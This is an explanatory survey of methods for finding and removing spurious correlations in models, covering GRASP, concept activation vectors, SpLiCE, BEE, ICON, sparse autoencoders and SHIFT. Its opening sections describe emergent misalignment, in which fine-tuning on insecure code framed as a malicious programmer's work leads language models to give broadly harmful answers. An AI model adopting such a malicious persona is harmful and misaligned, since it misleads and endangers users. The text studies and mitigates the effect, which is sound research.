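In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation. To create the insecure code, the experimenters asked a model to hide vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore combines a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone who means harm), and a model fine-tuned on these examples learns both. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues framed the same insecure code as teaching material, and the broad misalignment did not appear.

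Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentioned, because those answers depend on which persona the model adopts. Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time and other personas never do. If fine-tuning raises the probability that the model adopts the malicious persona from 0.1% to 10% on every kind of prompt, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.08% to 8%.

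Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed a method called GRASP to find and block such a factor without knowing in advance what it is. It rests on three assumptions about the gradient, the change to the weights that each training example calls for:

- The unwanted factor is coherent, so every example pushes a given weight matrix in the same direction on its account, though with varying strength.
- The task is complex, so its own effect is spread over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of vulnerability.
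- The factor is surprising to the original model, so its average push is much stronger than the task's.

If these hold, the strongest pattern in the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning should be the unwanted factor. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each connecting one input direction with one output direction, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition ranks them by strength. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that the match between the top pattern and the factor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

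1 − 2m/(a√k) − noise

where m is the strength of the task's average push, a that of the factor's, and k the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the factor's push is five times as strong as the task's and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 1 − 0.4/5 = 0.92, ignoring noise. If the pushes are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the lower limit is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

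GRASP first fine-tunes the model with LoRA in the usual way and records the top pattern in each weight matrix. It then discards this model, returns to the original and fine-tunes again, this time removing the recorded pattern from every gradient. For example, if the pattern occupies only the top-left entry of a small matrix and the gradient is

| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

GRASP changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the rest alone. The original weight in that position does not change. Unlike with methods that delete a concept from the model's activations, the model can still use whatever it knew about the persona before fine-tuning.

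The researchers tested GRASP on insecure code, on subtly wrong medical advice, and on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned to the political right:

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Vulnerable code on the trained task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Wrong medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
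| Wrong medical advice | Adherence to the trained style (0–5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Finance posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Finance posts | Substance of financial advice (0–5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. On the insecure-code task, GRASP did better than a version of it that found the direction from labelled examples of misaligned answers. Misalignment with that version was 0.6% after one pass through the data and rose to 3.3% after two, but with GRASP it was still zero after three.

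The other two results are less impressive than they look. In the medical test, in a count that includes incoherent answers, about 20 of 800 answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning and 5 after GRASP, so the fivefold reduction is based on few cases. In the finance test, the original model had a right-leaning probability of 0.336 and scored 1.69 for the substance of its advice. GRASP removed just over half of the political drift, but the advice was still much worse than before fine-tuning.

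Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also chose datasets for which their assumptions were plausible. If the task is simple, the strongest pattern may be the task itself, so someone still has to inspect the pattern before deciding whether to block it. A model trained on the web has already learned many unwanted associations. If it already links nurses with women, fine-tuning on data in which the nurses are women will strengthen that link only slightly, so the link may never appear as the strongest pattern. Even if it did, GRASP would only stop fine-tuning from strengthening the link, not remove it from the weights.

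## Finding entanglement in embeddings

Researchers can find associations that a model already has by examining its embeddings and activations. The simplest methods show that two concepts lie close together. Others identify the concepts in an embedding or in a classifier's weights, or estimate how much of a layer's variation each concept explains.

### Comparing directions by cosine

Caliskan and colleagues introduced the word-embedding association test in 2017 to measure stereotypes by cosine similarity. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) illustrates it with four lists of words, for mathematics ("algebra", "geometry"), the arts ("poetry", "symphony"), men ("man", "he") and women ("woman", "she"). Each word c on the first two lists gets a value

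g(c) = average cos(c, male words) − average cos(c, female words)

The effect size is the average g of the mathematics words minus the average g of the arts words, divided by the standard deviation of g over both lists combined. Suppose g is 0.10 for "algebra", 0.06 for "geometry", −0.02 for "poetry" and −0.06 for "symphony". The two averages, 0.08 and −0.04, differ by 0.12, and the standard deviation is 0.073, so the effect size is 1.64. It would still be 1.64 if every value were ten times smaller, so a large effect size can come from tiny differences in similarity.

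*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) identified two theoretical flaws that make the test overestimate associations. It proposed using the dot product of a word's embedding with a vector of length 1 that represents the association, such as a gender direction. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) pointed out that the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that a model has none, because another choice of words might reveal one.

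With photographs, a researcher first has to find a direction for each concept. For the ten photographs in the earlier example, subtracting averages gave a "horse" direction of (1, 0.6), and the same calculation gives a "grass" direction of (0.6, 1). Their cosine similarity is 1.2/1.36 = 0.88, even though that network represents horse and grass with separate activations. A high cosine between two concept directions can therefore come entirely from the examples used to find them.

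### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction from the activations of examples without a concept towards those of examples with it. Researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear probe. A later version, the Pattern-CAV, is less sensitive to noise. For a yes-or-no concept, the Pattern-CAV points from the average activation of examples without the concept to the average of those with it, so it also picks up correlated concepts.

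*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) therefore recommends taking all the examples for an unwanted concept's vector from one class. Of the five horse photographs in the example, four show grass and one shows sand. The difference between the averages for grass and sand is (0, 1), which has no horse component.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed CAVs for the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties often appear together in its pictures of men, and the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions. A later paper on ICON, a method described below, describes them as nearly the same. Erogullari and colleagues score how separate a concept is from the others as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its vector and theirs. If horse and grass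 were the only concepts, each would score 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

The overlap causes unwanted changes when someone uses a vector to edit an image. When the researchers added the "necktie" vector to encoded portraits, the new pictures had neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses. They then adjusted all the vectors together, penalizing any nonzero cosine between the vectors for two different concepts. The new "necktie" vector added the necktie with much less effect on the face.

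On average, the adjusted vectors still separated examples with a concept from those without it almost as well as before. The vector for "pale skin" improved the most, and the one for "young" worsened the most. A very strong penalty sharply reduced accuracy. Some overlap is legitimate. CelebA labels "goatee", "mustache" and "no beard" separately, and vectors at right angles would hide how closely these are related. The adjustment changes only the vectors, so it doesn't show that the concepts are separate in the model itself.

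A CAV can also help test whether a concept affects the output. In a method called TCAV, researchers calculate the share of examples for which a small step along the vector would raise the model's score for a class. A share of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

But an entangled vector can make this test fail. Suppose the network in the example computes its "horse" score only from the horse activation. Each step along the "grass" direction (0.6, 1) also raises the horse activation by 0.6, so the "horse" score rises for all ten photographs. The TCAV result is 1, the highest possible, for a concept that the network does not use. Steps along (0, 1), the vector from horse photographs only, would not change the score.

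### Naming the concepts in a CLIP embedding

Researchers using CAVs have to choose the concepts and collect labelled examples of each. SpLiCE needs no labelled examples, because CLIP's text encoder can embed the name of any concept. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from LAION-400M captions, leaving out near-duplicates. SpLiCE approximates an image's embedding as a sum of a few of these concepts by minimising

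‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σᵢ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

where z is the image embedding, the columns of C are the text embeddings of the concepts, and w holds the concepts' weights. The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to 0. CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from z and the average concept embedding from each column of C.

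If the concepts were all at right angles, the best weight for each would be its dot product with the image, minus λ, or 0 if the result is negative. An image with dot products of 0.80 with "horse", 0.59 with "grass" and 0.08 with "sofa" would get weights of 0.70, 0.49 and 0 when λ is 0.1. Real text embeddings overlap, so weight given to "horse" might equally have gone to "pony". With Bhalla and colleagues' settings, most images had 5 to 20 concepts with nonzero weights.

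Adding up the weights over a class shows what its pictures have in common. For the class "woman" in CIFAR100, a collection of small labelled photographs, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. The only clothing concepts in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers looked at the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

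Some of the concepts come from CLIP rather than from the pictures. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's "kimono" class, although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. A user has to look at the pictures to tell whether a concept comes from them or from CLIP.

SpLiCE also omits part of the embedding. Replacing CLIP's embeddings with its approximations left accuracy at 96% on one set of photographs but lowered it from 92% to 83% on another. The approximations often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than approximations built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part has little to do with meaning, but it could also include concepts outside the vocabulary.

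Even a complete description of the embeddings would not show how a classifier uses them. A classifier trained on CIFAR100 might use swimwear to recognise women, or it might not.

### Concepts in a classifier's weights

BEE, earlier called WASP, examines the weights of a trained classifier. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) added a linear layer to CLIP, with one weight vector for each class. They set each vector to the text embedding of the class's name, then trained the layer on labelled pictures. Training moves the weights away from the name and towards whatever helps predict the class. For example, the weights for "fire truck" can move towards firefighters. Because the weights and the text embeddings share a space, the researchers can compare the trained weights with the embedding of any phrase.

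To find candidate phrases, they used one model to caption the training pictures and a program to extract keywords. They then used a language model and the WordNet database to remove phrases related to any of the classes. For each remaining concept c, the score for class k is

s = wₖ · c − minⱼ (wⱼ · c)

where wₖ holds the weights for class k and the second term is the lowest dot product with any class. Suppose "firemen" has dot products of 0.40 with "fire truck", 0.10 with "lobster" and 0.05 with "peafowl". Its score for "fire truck" is 0.35. A phrase such as "sunny day", with dot products of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, scores only 0.05 because it favours no class. BEE keeps the concepts that rank above the point where the scores level off.

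Păduraru and colleagues checked three of the concepts that BEE found in a classifier trained on ImageNet. They used Flux to generate 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 with the concept added, and checked that the pictures matched the prompts. None of the pictures was meant to show the class that BEE linked to the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the classifier assigned to each class:

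| Animal | Added concept | Correct, animal alone | Correct, concept added | Class linked to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | 93.4 (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | 36.6 (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | 37.2 (American lobster) |

The classifier never chose the linked class when the animal was alone. Accuracy could have fallen partly because the animals were smaller or less prominent in the crowded pictures, but that wouldn't explain why the classifier so often chose the specific class BEE had identified. The three cases are demonstrations, so they don't measure how often BEE's other suggestions are right.

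Other image models trained on ImageNet without CLIP made similar mistakes. With firemen in the picture, ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl and Swin-B 81.5%. Păduraru and colleagues take this as evidence that the association comes mainly from ImageNet, where firefighters often appear with fire trucks. They acknowledge that they cannot formally separate what the classifier learned on ImageNet from what CLIP had already learned. BEE's score uses the final weights rather than their change during training, and CLIP probably placed "firemen" near "fire truck" before the classifier was trained.

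A training experiment gives further evidence that the classifiers use some of these concepts. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The researchers removed every training picture in which the bird and background didn't match. A classifier trained on the rest was right 43.2% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. Adding a training penalty for linking BEE's concepts to one class more than another raised this to 57.9%, while the same penalty with random unrelated concepts raised it to 46.6%. On CelebA, using BEE's concepts raised the worst result only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

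BEE also works on text. In a classifier for notes on chest X-rays, it found a link between the phrase "chest examination" and the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note raised the share of "no finding" notes classified correctly by 2.1% and lowered the share for notes with a finding by 2.2%. The effect was small, but some of the added errors were missed diseases.

### Readable is not the same as used

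The main objection to most of these methods is that a concept can be readable from a model's activations without affecting its answers. Earlier examples showed this, and also that an accurate probe may be detecting a correlated concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can also be accurate by fitting noise. To check for a related problem, researchers give each word a random label and see whether a probe can learn the labels. If it can, high accuracy on the real concept may come only from memorising the words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains.

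Many different probes can also be equally accurate, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. The earlier horse probe, with weights (1, 0), sorts all ten photographs correctly, and so does one with weights (1, 0.6) and a constant of −0.8. Their accuracy doesn't show which of the two directions the network uses, if it uses either.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes three claims that people often make with the same words. The weakest is that a probe works on new examples like those it was trained on. A stronger claim is that the probe still works after someone changes the input, for instance by removing the horse and leaving the meadow. The strongest is that changing the signal inside the model changes what the model does.

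Several experiments from 2026 found large gaps between how well a concept can be read from a model's representations and how much the directions found there affect its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four language models represent which broader category a thing belongs to. The researchers could read the category from all four, with accuracies of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found had little effect on the words the model predicted.

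*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe meant to detect whether a language model treats a statement as true. The internal features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones behind the model's true-or-false answers. When features were chosen partly by how active they were, switching them off changed the answer 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the most closely aligned features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two small language models, the features behind a probe's score were mostly different from those behind the generated text.

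A concept score can carry unrelated information even when a model uses it. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that base their answers on concept scores, as the knee-diagnosis models described earlier do. In one illustration, a classifier that sorts celebrities by gender raises its score for "young" when a basketball team's name is visible.

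To detect extra information in a model's concept scores, Debole and colleagues select the concepts that should be least useful for predicting the answer. They train one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true values of these concepts and another to predict it from the model's scores for them. If the second is more accurate, the scores contain information beyond the concepts themselves. Across three kinds of model and three datasets, the accuracy of the concept scores was a poor predictor of their quality in other respects.

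The examples used for an audit can also make an unused concept look important. Suppose a layer keeps only the horse activation and discards the one for grass. A probe can still predict grass from the horse activation, and be right for eight of the ten photographs. If the auditor leaves out the horse on sand and the empty meadow, the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, even though the network hasn't changed.

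### How ICON divides up a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method that analyses all the concepts together. ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome the model predicts. It needs labelled examples that the model did not train on.

The first step uses a technique called partial least squares. Let H be the table of activations, with one row for each example, and C the table of concept labels and outcomes, both scaled so that every column has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ICON finds the lists of weights u and v, each of length 1, that give the largest value of

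Cov(Hu, Cv)

ICON pairs a mixture of activations with the mixture of concepts that varies most closely with it. It then subtracts what that pair explains and finds the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the activation and concept tables.

The second step divides the variance that each pair explains among the original concepts. ICON takes the concept with the largest weight in the mixture first and credits it with all the variance it can explain. The concept with the next largest weight gets credit only for what it adds, and so on. After adding up the results over all pairs, the shares for each layer satisfy

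Σₖ Imp(k) + unexplained = 1

where Imp(k) is the share credited to concept k.

In the layer that keeps only the horse activation, grass on its own would explain 36% of the variance, because the correlation between horse and grass is 0.6 and 0.6² = 0.36. But "horse" has the larger weight in ICON's mixture, so it comes first and explains all of the variance, leaving 0% for "grass".

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that giving shared variance to the stronger concept is a convention, because no one can tell from the data which concept it belongs to. Suppose a layer adds the horse activation to 0.9 times the grass activation. "Horse" again comes first and explains 82% of the variance, leaving 18% for "grass", even though the layer depends almost equally on both. The convention reduces false alarms, but it can make a concept the model uses look much less important than it is.

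### Tests of ICON

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes, where they controlled the causal relationships. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images and 85 did not, although 60 of those 85 were correlated with a concept that did. For each layer, the researchers calculated the share of variance that each concept caused and compared it with the estimates from ICON and seven other methods. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

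Across 90 networks, ICON's average error was 0.34 two layers before the output and 0.22 one layer before it. The best other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression method did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. As the correlation of the irrelevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance a linear probe assigned to them rose by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

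The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true answer was defined as a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probes and CAVs measure other things, and Rane and colleagues note that part of these methods' error comes from this difference in scale. An error of 0.34 means that about a third of the importance went to the wrong concepts.

The simulation also shows that a concept can have a large share of the importance in an inner layer even when the model barely uses it for the prediction. Two layers before the output, 72–84% of the true importance belonged to things that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome, compared with only 1–2% at the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers to see whether it affects the prediction.

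For a more realistic test, they used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection. They removed the 795 pictures that showed the edge of a microscope lens before training a clean model. Then they pasted an artificial lens into between 10% and 90% of the melanoma pictures in the test data, which produced correlations between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The clean model was trained without lens pictures, so it could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma.

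ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, whatever the correlation. With linear probes, the lens's share rose with the correlation and reached 12%. The shares covered nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, so equal scores would have given the lens 5.6%. Two kinds of CAV also gave it a high score throughout. The test assumes that the lens's correct share is zero, but a model can react to an unfamiliar object it never learned to use. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the lens would have tested that assumption.

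To check that ICON didn't always give low scores, the researchers also trained nine models on pictures in which 10% to 90% of the melanomas had the lens. The share ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0% for the clean model to 43% for the model trained with the most lenses. The accuracy due to the lens rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points over the nine models. The lens was detectable in the early layers of both the clean model and the model trained with lenses in 40% of the melanomas, but it persisted to the output only in the second.

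Rane and colleagues then used ICON on two models of brain scans, where the right answer was unknown. The first model distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ICON, the predictions depended mainly on the person's sex, and drinking explained almost nothing more. The probes also pointed to body mass index and a history of addiction. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result.

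The second model estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the predictions to age and less than 1% to each of the other concepts. Probes ranked age first, employment status second and sex third. The employment result is a typical false alarm, because older people are more likely to be retired.

The researchers tested eight of the highest-ranked concepts in two other ways. For six of the concepts, they built a test set in which the concept was unrelated to age, and the model's error did not change significantly on any of these sets. They couldn't do this for employment status, because the youngest group included no retired people. They also used a more sensitive statistical test to look for any link between the predictions and a concept that age and the other seven concepts could not explain. They found such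 links for the date of the scan, reaction time and how often people drank alcohol, which were the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age.

### Named concepts and linear encoding

ICON can score only the concepts that someone has listed, and it needs labels for each. A few hundred labelled examples were enough in the simulation. If a model relies on a ruler beside the lesion and nobody has listed rulers, ICON may leave the ruler's effect in the unexplained share or credit it to a listed concept that is correlated with rulers. Labels from another AI model would be cheaper than expert labels, but Debole and colleagues found that the two can differ noticeably.

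ICON also assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly. Suppose a network gives an activation of 1 to very small and very large lesions and 0 to medium ones. The activation depends entirely on size, but if very small and very large lesions are equally common, its correlation with size is 0 and ICON attributes none of the activation to size. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones did. A linear method can therefore miss a concept that the model encodes.

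The unexplained share doesn't distinguish between a missing concept and a non-linear one. It was about 22% for the brain-age predictions. In the hidden layers of the skin-lesion models, the listed artefacts and diagnoses left roughly 80% or more of the variation unexplained.

Another method can suggest concepts that nobody thought to list. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how strongly the concepts inside an image classifier influence one another, then looks for concepts that strongly influence a class but are rarely active alongside it in pictures of that class. In a model trained on ImageNet, the method found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird" without human labels. An auditor could add such concepts to ICON's list, but would first have to collect labelled examples.

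## Tracing entanglement to features, weights and training data

Attribution methods trace a model's output back to parts of the input, internal features, weights or training examples. Some only observe the model, while others change something and measure the effect.

Suppose a network is shown the ten photographs from the earlier example, and it answers "horse" whenever its horse activation is 1 and ignores its grass activation. It will answer "horse" for four of the five photographs with grass and one of the five without, so grass appears to raise the rate from 20% to 80%. But setting the grass activation to 0 for every photograph changes none of the answers. Comparing the answers with and without grass can't separate the effect of grass from the effect of horses, because the two tend to appear together in the photographs. An intervention can break that link inside the model or in the data,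 for instance by retraining the model without the pictures that pair them.

### Why sparse autoencoders merge correlated concepts

Sparse autoencoders give researchers internal features to which they can attribute an output. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic design:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x holds the model's activations, h the strengths of the features, and x̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

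‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. Neither term specifies which concepts the autoencoder should find. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out a loophole in the second penalty. Halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction halves its penalty without changing the reconstruction. Developers close the loophole by fixing the lengths at 1 or by including them in the penalty. Other designs limit the number of active features directly. In *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025), the limit rises from 20 towards 320 as the text gets more complex.

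The penalty on active features pushes the autoencoder to merge concepts that appear together. Suppose a model represents "horse" as (1, 0) and "saddle" as (0, 1), so a sentence with both gives (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct this with strengths of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If the two words never appear apart, the merged feature is the better solution.

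Feature absorption is a related failure that can occur when one concept implies another, as "waitress" implies "female". If each concept has its own feature, a sentence about a waitress activates both. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building the female direction into its "waitress" feature and leaving the "female" feature off. The "female" feature then means "female, except waitresses", so an auditor who switches it off does not remove the gender information about waitresses. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that absorption was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer features active at once.

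An autoencoder with too few features has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) named. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for the ten photographs, which adds the same pair of numbers to the reconstruction whenever there is a horse. If it adds (1, 0), the reconstruction omits the grass that appears in four of the five horse photographs, and the squared errors total 4. If it adds the average of the horse photographs, (1, 0.8), the errors total 0.8. The best "horse" feature therefore includes grass, even with no penalty on active features. A second feature would solve this, but larger autoencoders are more prone to absorption. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which train nested sets of features of increasing size, are a partial remedy. Karvonen and colleagues found that these autoencoders separated concepts better than other designs, although their reconstructions were slightly worse.

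The result also depends on an autoencoder's random starting weights. Brzozowski and Chung note that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting weights often learn different features. An auditor may therefore find a merged feature in one and separate features in the other.

### How much correlation the methods tolerate

In the December 2025 study described earlier, in which setting one feature to a high value also changed other concepts, Mueller and colleagues tested how strongly two concepts can correlate before these methods confuse them. They generated 382,459 training sentences and controlled how often certain concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. For each concept, they then found the feature whose activity correlated best with the labels of 1,007 test sentences. The score is the average of these correlations, so 1 would be perfect.

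Linear probes, which learn from labels, scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9 between the concepts. Their scores stayed level up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, as did those of SpADE, an autoencoder that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. By comparison, the correlation between horse and grass in the ten photographs is 0.6.

SSAEs are autoencoders that learn from the differences between two inputs' activations. Their scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no method can separate two fully correlated concepts without extra assumptions, so the result at 1.0 depends on the assumptions SSAEs make. The sentences also came from an artificial grammar with only four concepts, so 0.5 is a poor guide to what correlation is safe in web text.

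A score could be steady without being high. Each concept was spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Switching off only the best feature for a concept may therefore leave much of the concept in place.

Mueller and colleagues also changed two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The side effects they had found therefore came from individual features acting on several concepts, not from interactions between features.

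### SHIFT and the Bias in Bios biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method that uses autoencoder features to remove an unwanted association from a classifier. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a 2019 collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender.

Researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these biographies, so the classifier could fit the labels using either one. They then tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It predicted the correct profession in 61.9% of cases, but its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4%.

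To find the features behind these answers, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's penalty would rise if each feature were set to 0:

effect of a = m(a set to 0) − m(a unchanged)

where a is the feature's strength and m is −ln p, with p the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The autoencoders had 64 features for every activation, so measuring each effect separately would have taken too long. A quick estimate multiplies the change in the feature, −a, by the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes as a changes.

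This estimate can be badly wrong when the classifier is confident. Suppose p = 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵃ) and the feature's strength, a, is 2. Setting a to 0 lowers p from 0.98 to 0.5 and raises the penalty by 0.67. But the gradient at a = 2 is −0.036, which gives an estimate of 0.07. Averaging the gradient over ten points from a = 0 to a = 1.8 gives a closer estimate, 0.77. Marks and colleagues used this method, called integrated gradients.

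It left them with 67 features to inspect. They looked at the passages that activated each feature most and at the words whose probability changed when they turned the feature off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, and set those 55 to 0. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the biased biographies with those features still off.

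The table shows the results on the balanced set, in percent. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of profession and gender.

| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
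| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT did as well overall as using balanced labels to choose features, and better on the worst group. With further training, it nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers could not apply SHIFT to individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose neurons, the results were much worse.

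The test was favourable in some ways, because gender is easy for people to recognise and the classifier had only two professions to separate. If absorption had made "female" part of a "nurse" feature, the researchers would have had to choose between keeping some of the bias and losing some of the information about profession. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect that part feature by feature.

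### Scoring the removal of a spurious correlation

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders called spurious correlation removal (SCR). A program replaces the human judge. It finds the features most closely associated with the unwanted concept, such as gender, and sets a fixed number of them to 0. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

SCR = (A_off − A_biased) / (A_best − A_biased)

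A_biased is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_off is its accuracy with the features turned off, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. According to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a score of 1 means the autoencoder removed all of the bias. SHIFT's results before further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Automatic scores are much lower. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), two sets of scores started at about 0.1 with two features switched off. One rose to 0.45 with 50 off and the other to 0.53 with 100 off, but both had fallen to about a third with 500 off. Switching off that many features probably also removes information about profession. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin measured 0.17 with ten features off and 0.35 with 500 off, using a public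 autoencoder with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B.

Chanin's main finding was that the SCR score is unreliable. With 500 features turned off, it fell as autoencoders were trained for longer, which would mean that an untrained one is best. With ten turned off, it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to check how well each autoencoder recovered them. When many features were turned off, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. He concluded that researchers should stop using SCR to evaluate autoencoders.

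This weakens claims based on small differences in the score. Brzozowski and Chung, for example, reported that their training method improved SCR consistently for one model, but for Gemma 2 2B only when more than about 110 features were active at once. Chanin found that when 500 features are turned off, the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be reliable. His criticism does not affect the SHIFT experiment, which measured a classifier's accuracy directly and did not rank autoencoders.

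### What switching off a feature proves

When SHIFT changed the classifier's internal features, the classifier's answers changed too. This shows that those features affected the answers, which correlations alone could not have shown. But Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that interventions can also mislead.

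One problem is that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction also deletes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The output may change for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + W_D(h′ − h)

where h′ holds the feature strengths after the edit. If h′ equals h, the activations stay exactly as they were.

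An edit can also change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a demonstration of this by Makelov and colleagues. For example, a network might have two activations. The first is 1 for a horse and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on the output. The second determines the output but is 0 for every photograph. A researcher who suspects that the direction (0.71, 0.71) represents "horse" takes the activations for a horse photograph, (1, 0), and copies their component along this direction into the activations for a photograph without a horse. Those activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. The edit works even though the network never uses its horse activation. The researcher could catch the mistake by comparing the edited values with those from real photographs, where the second activation is never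 0.5.

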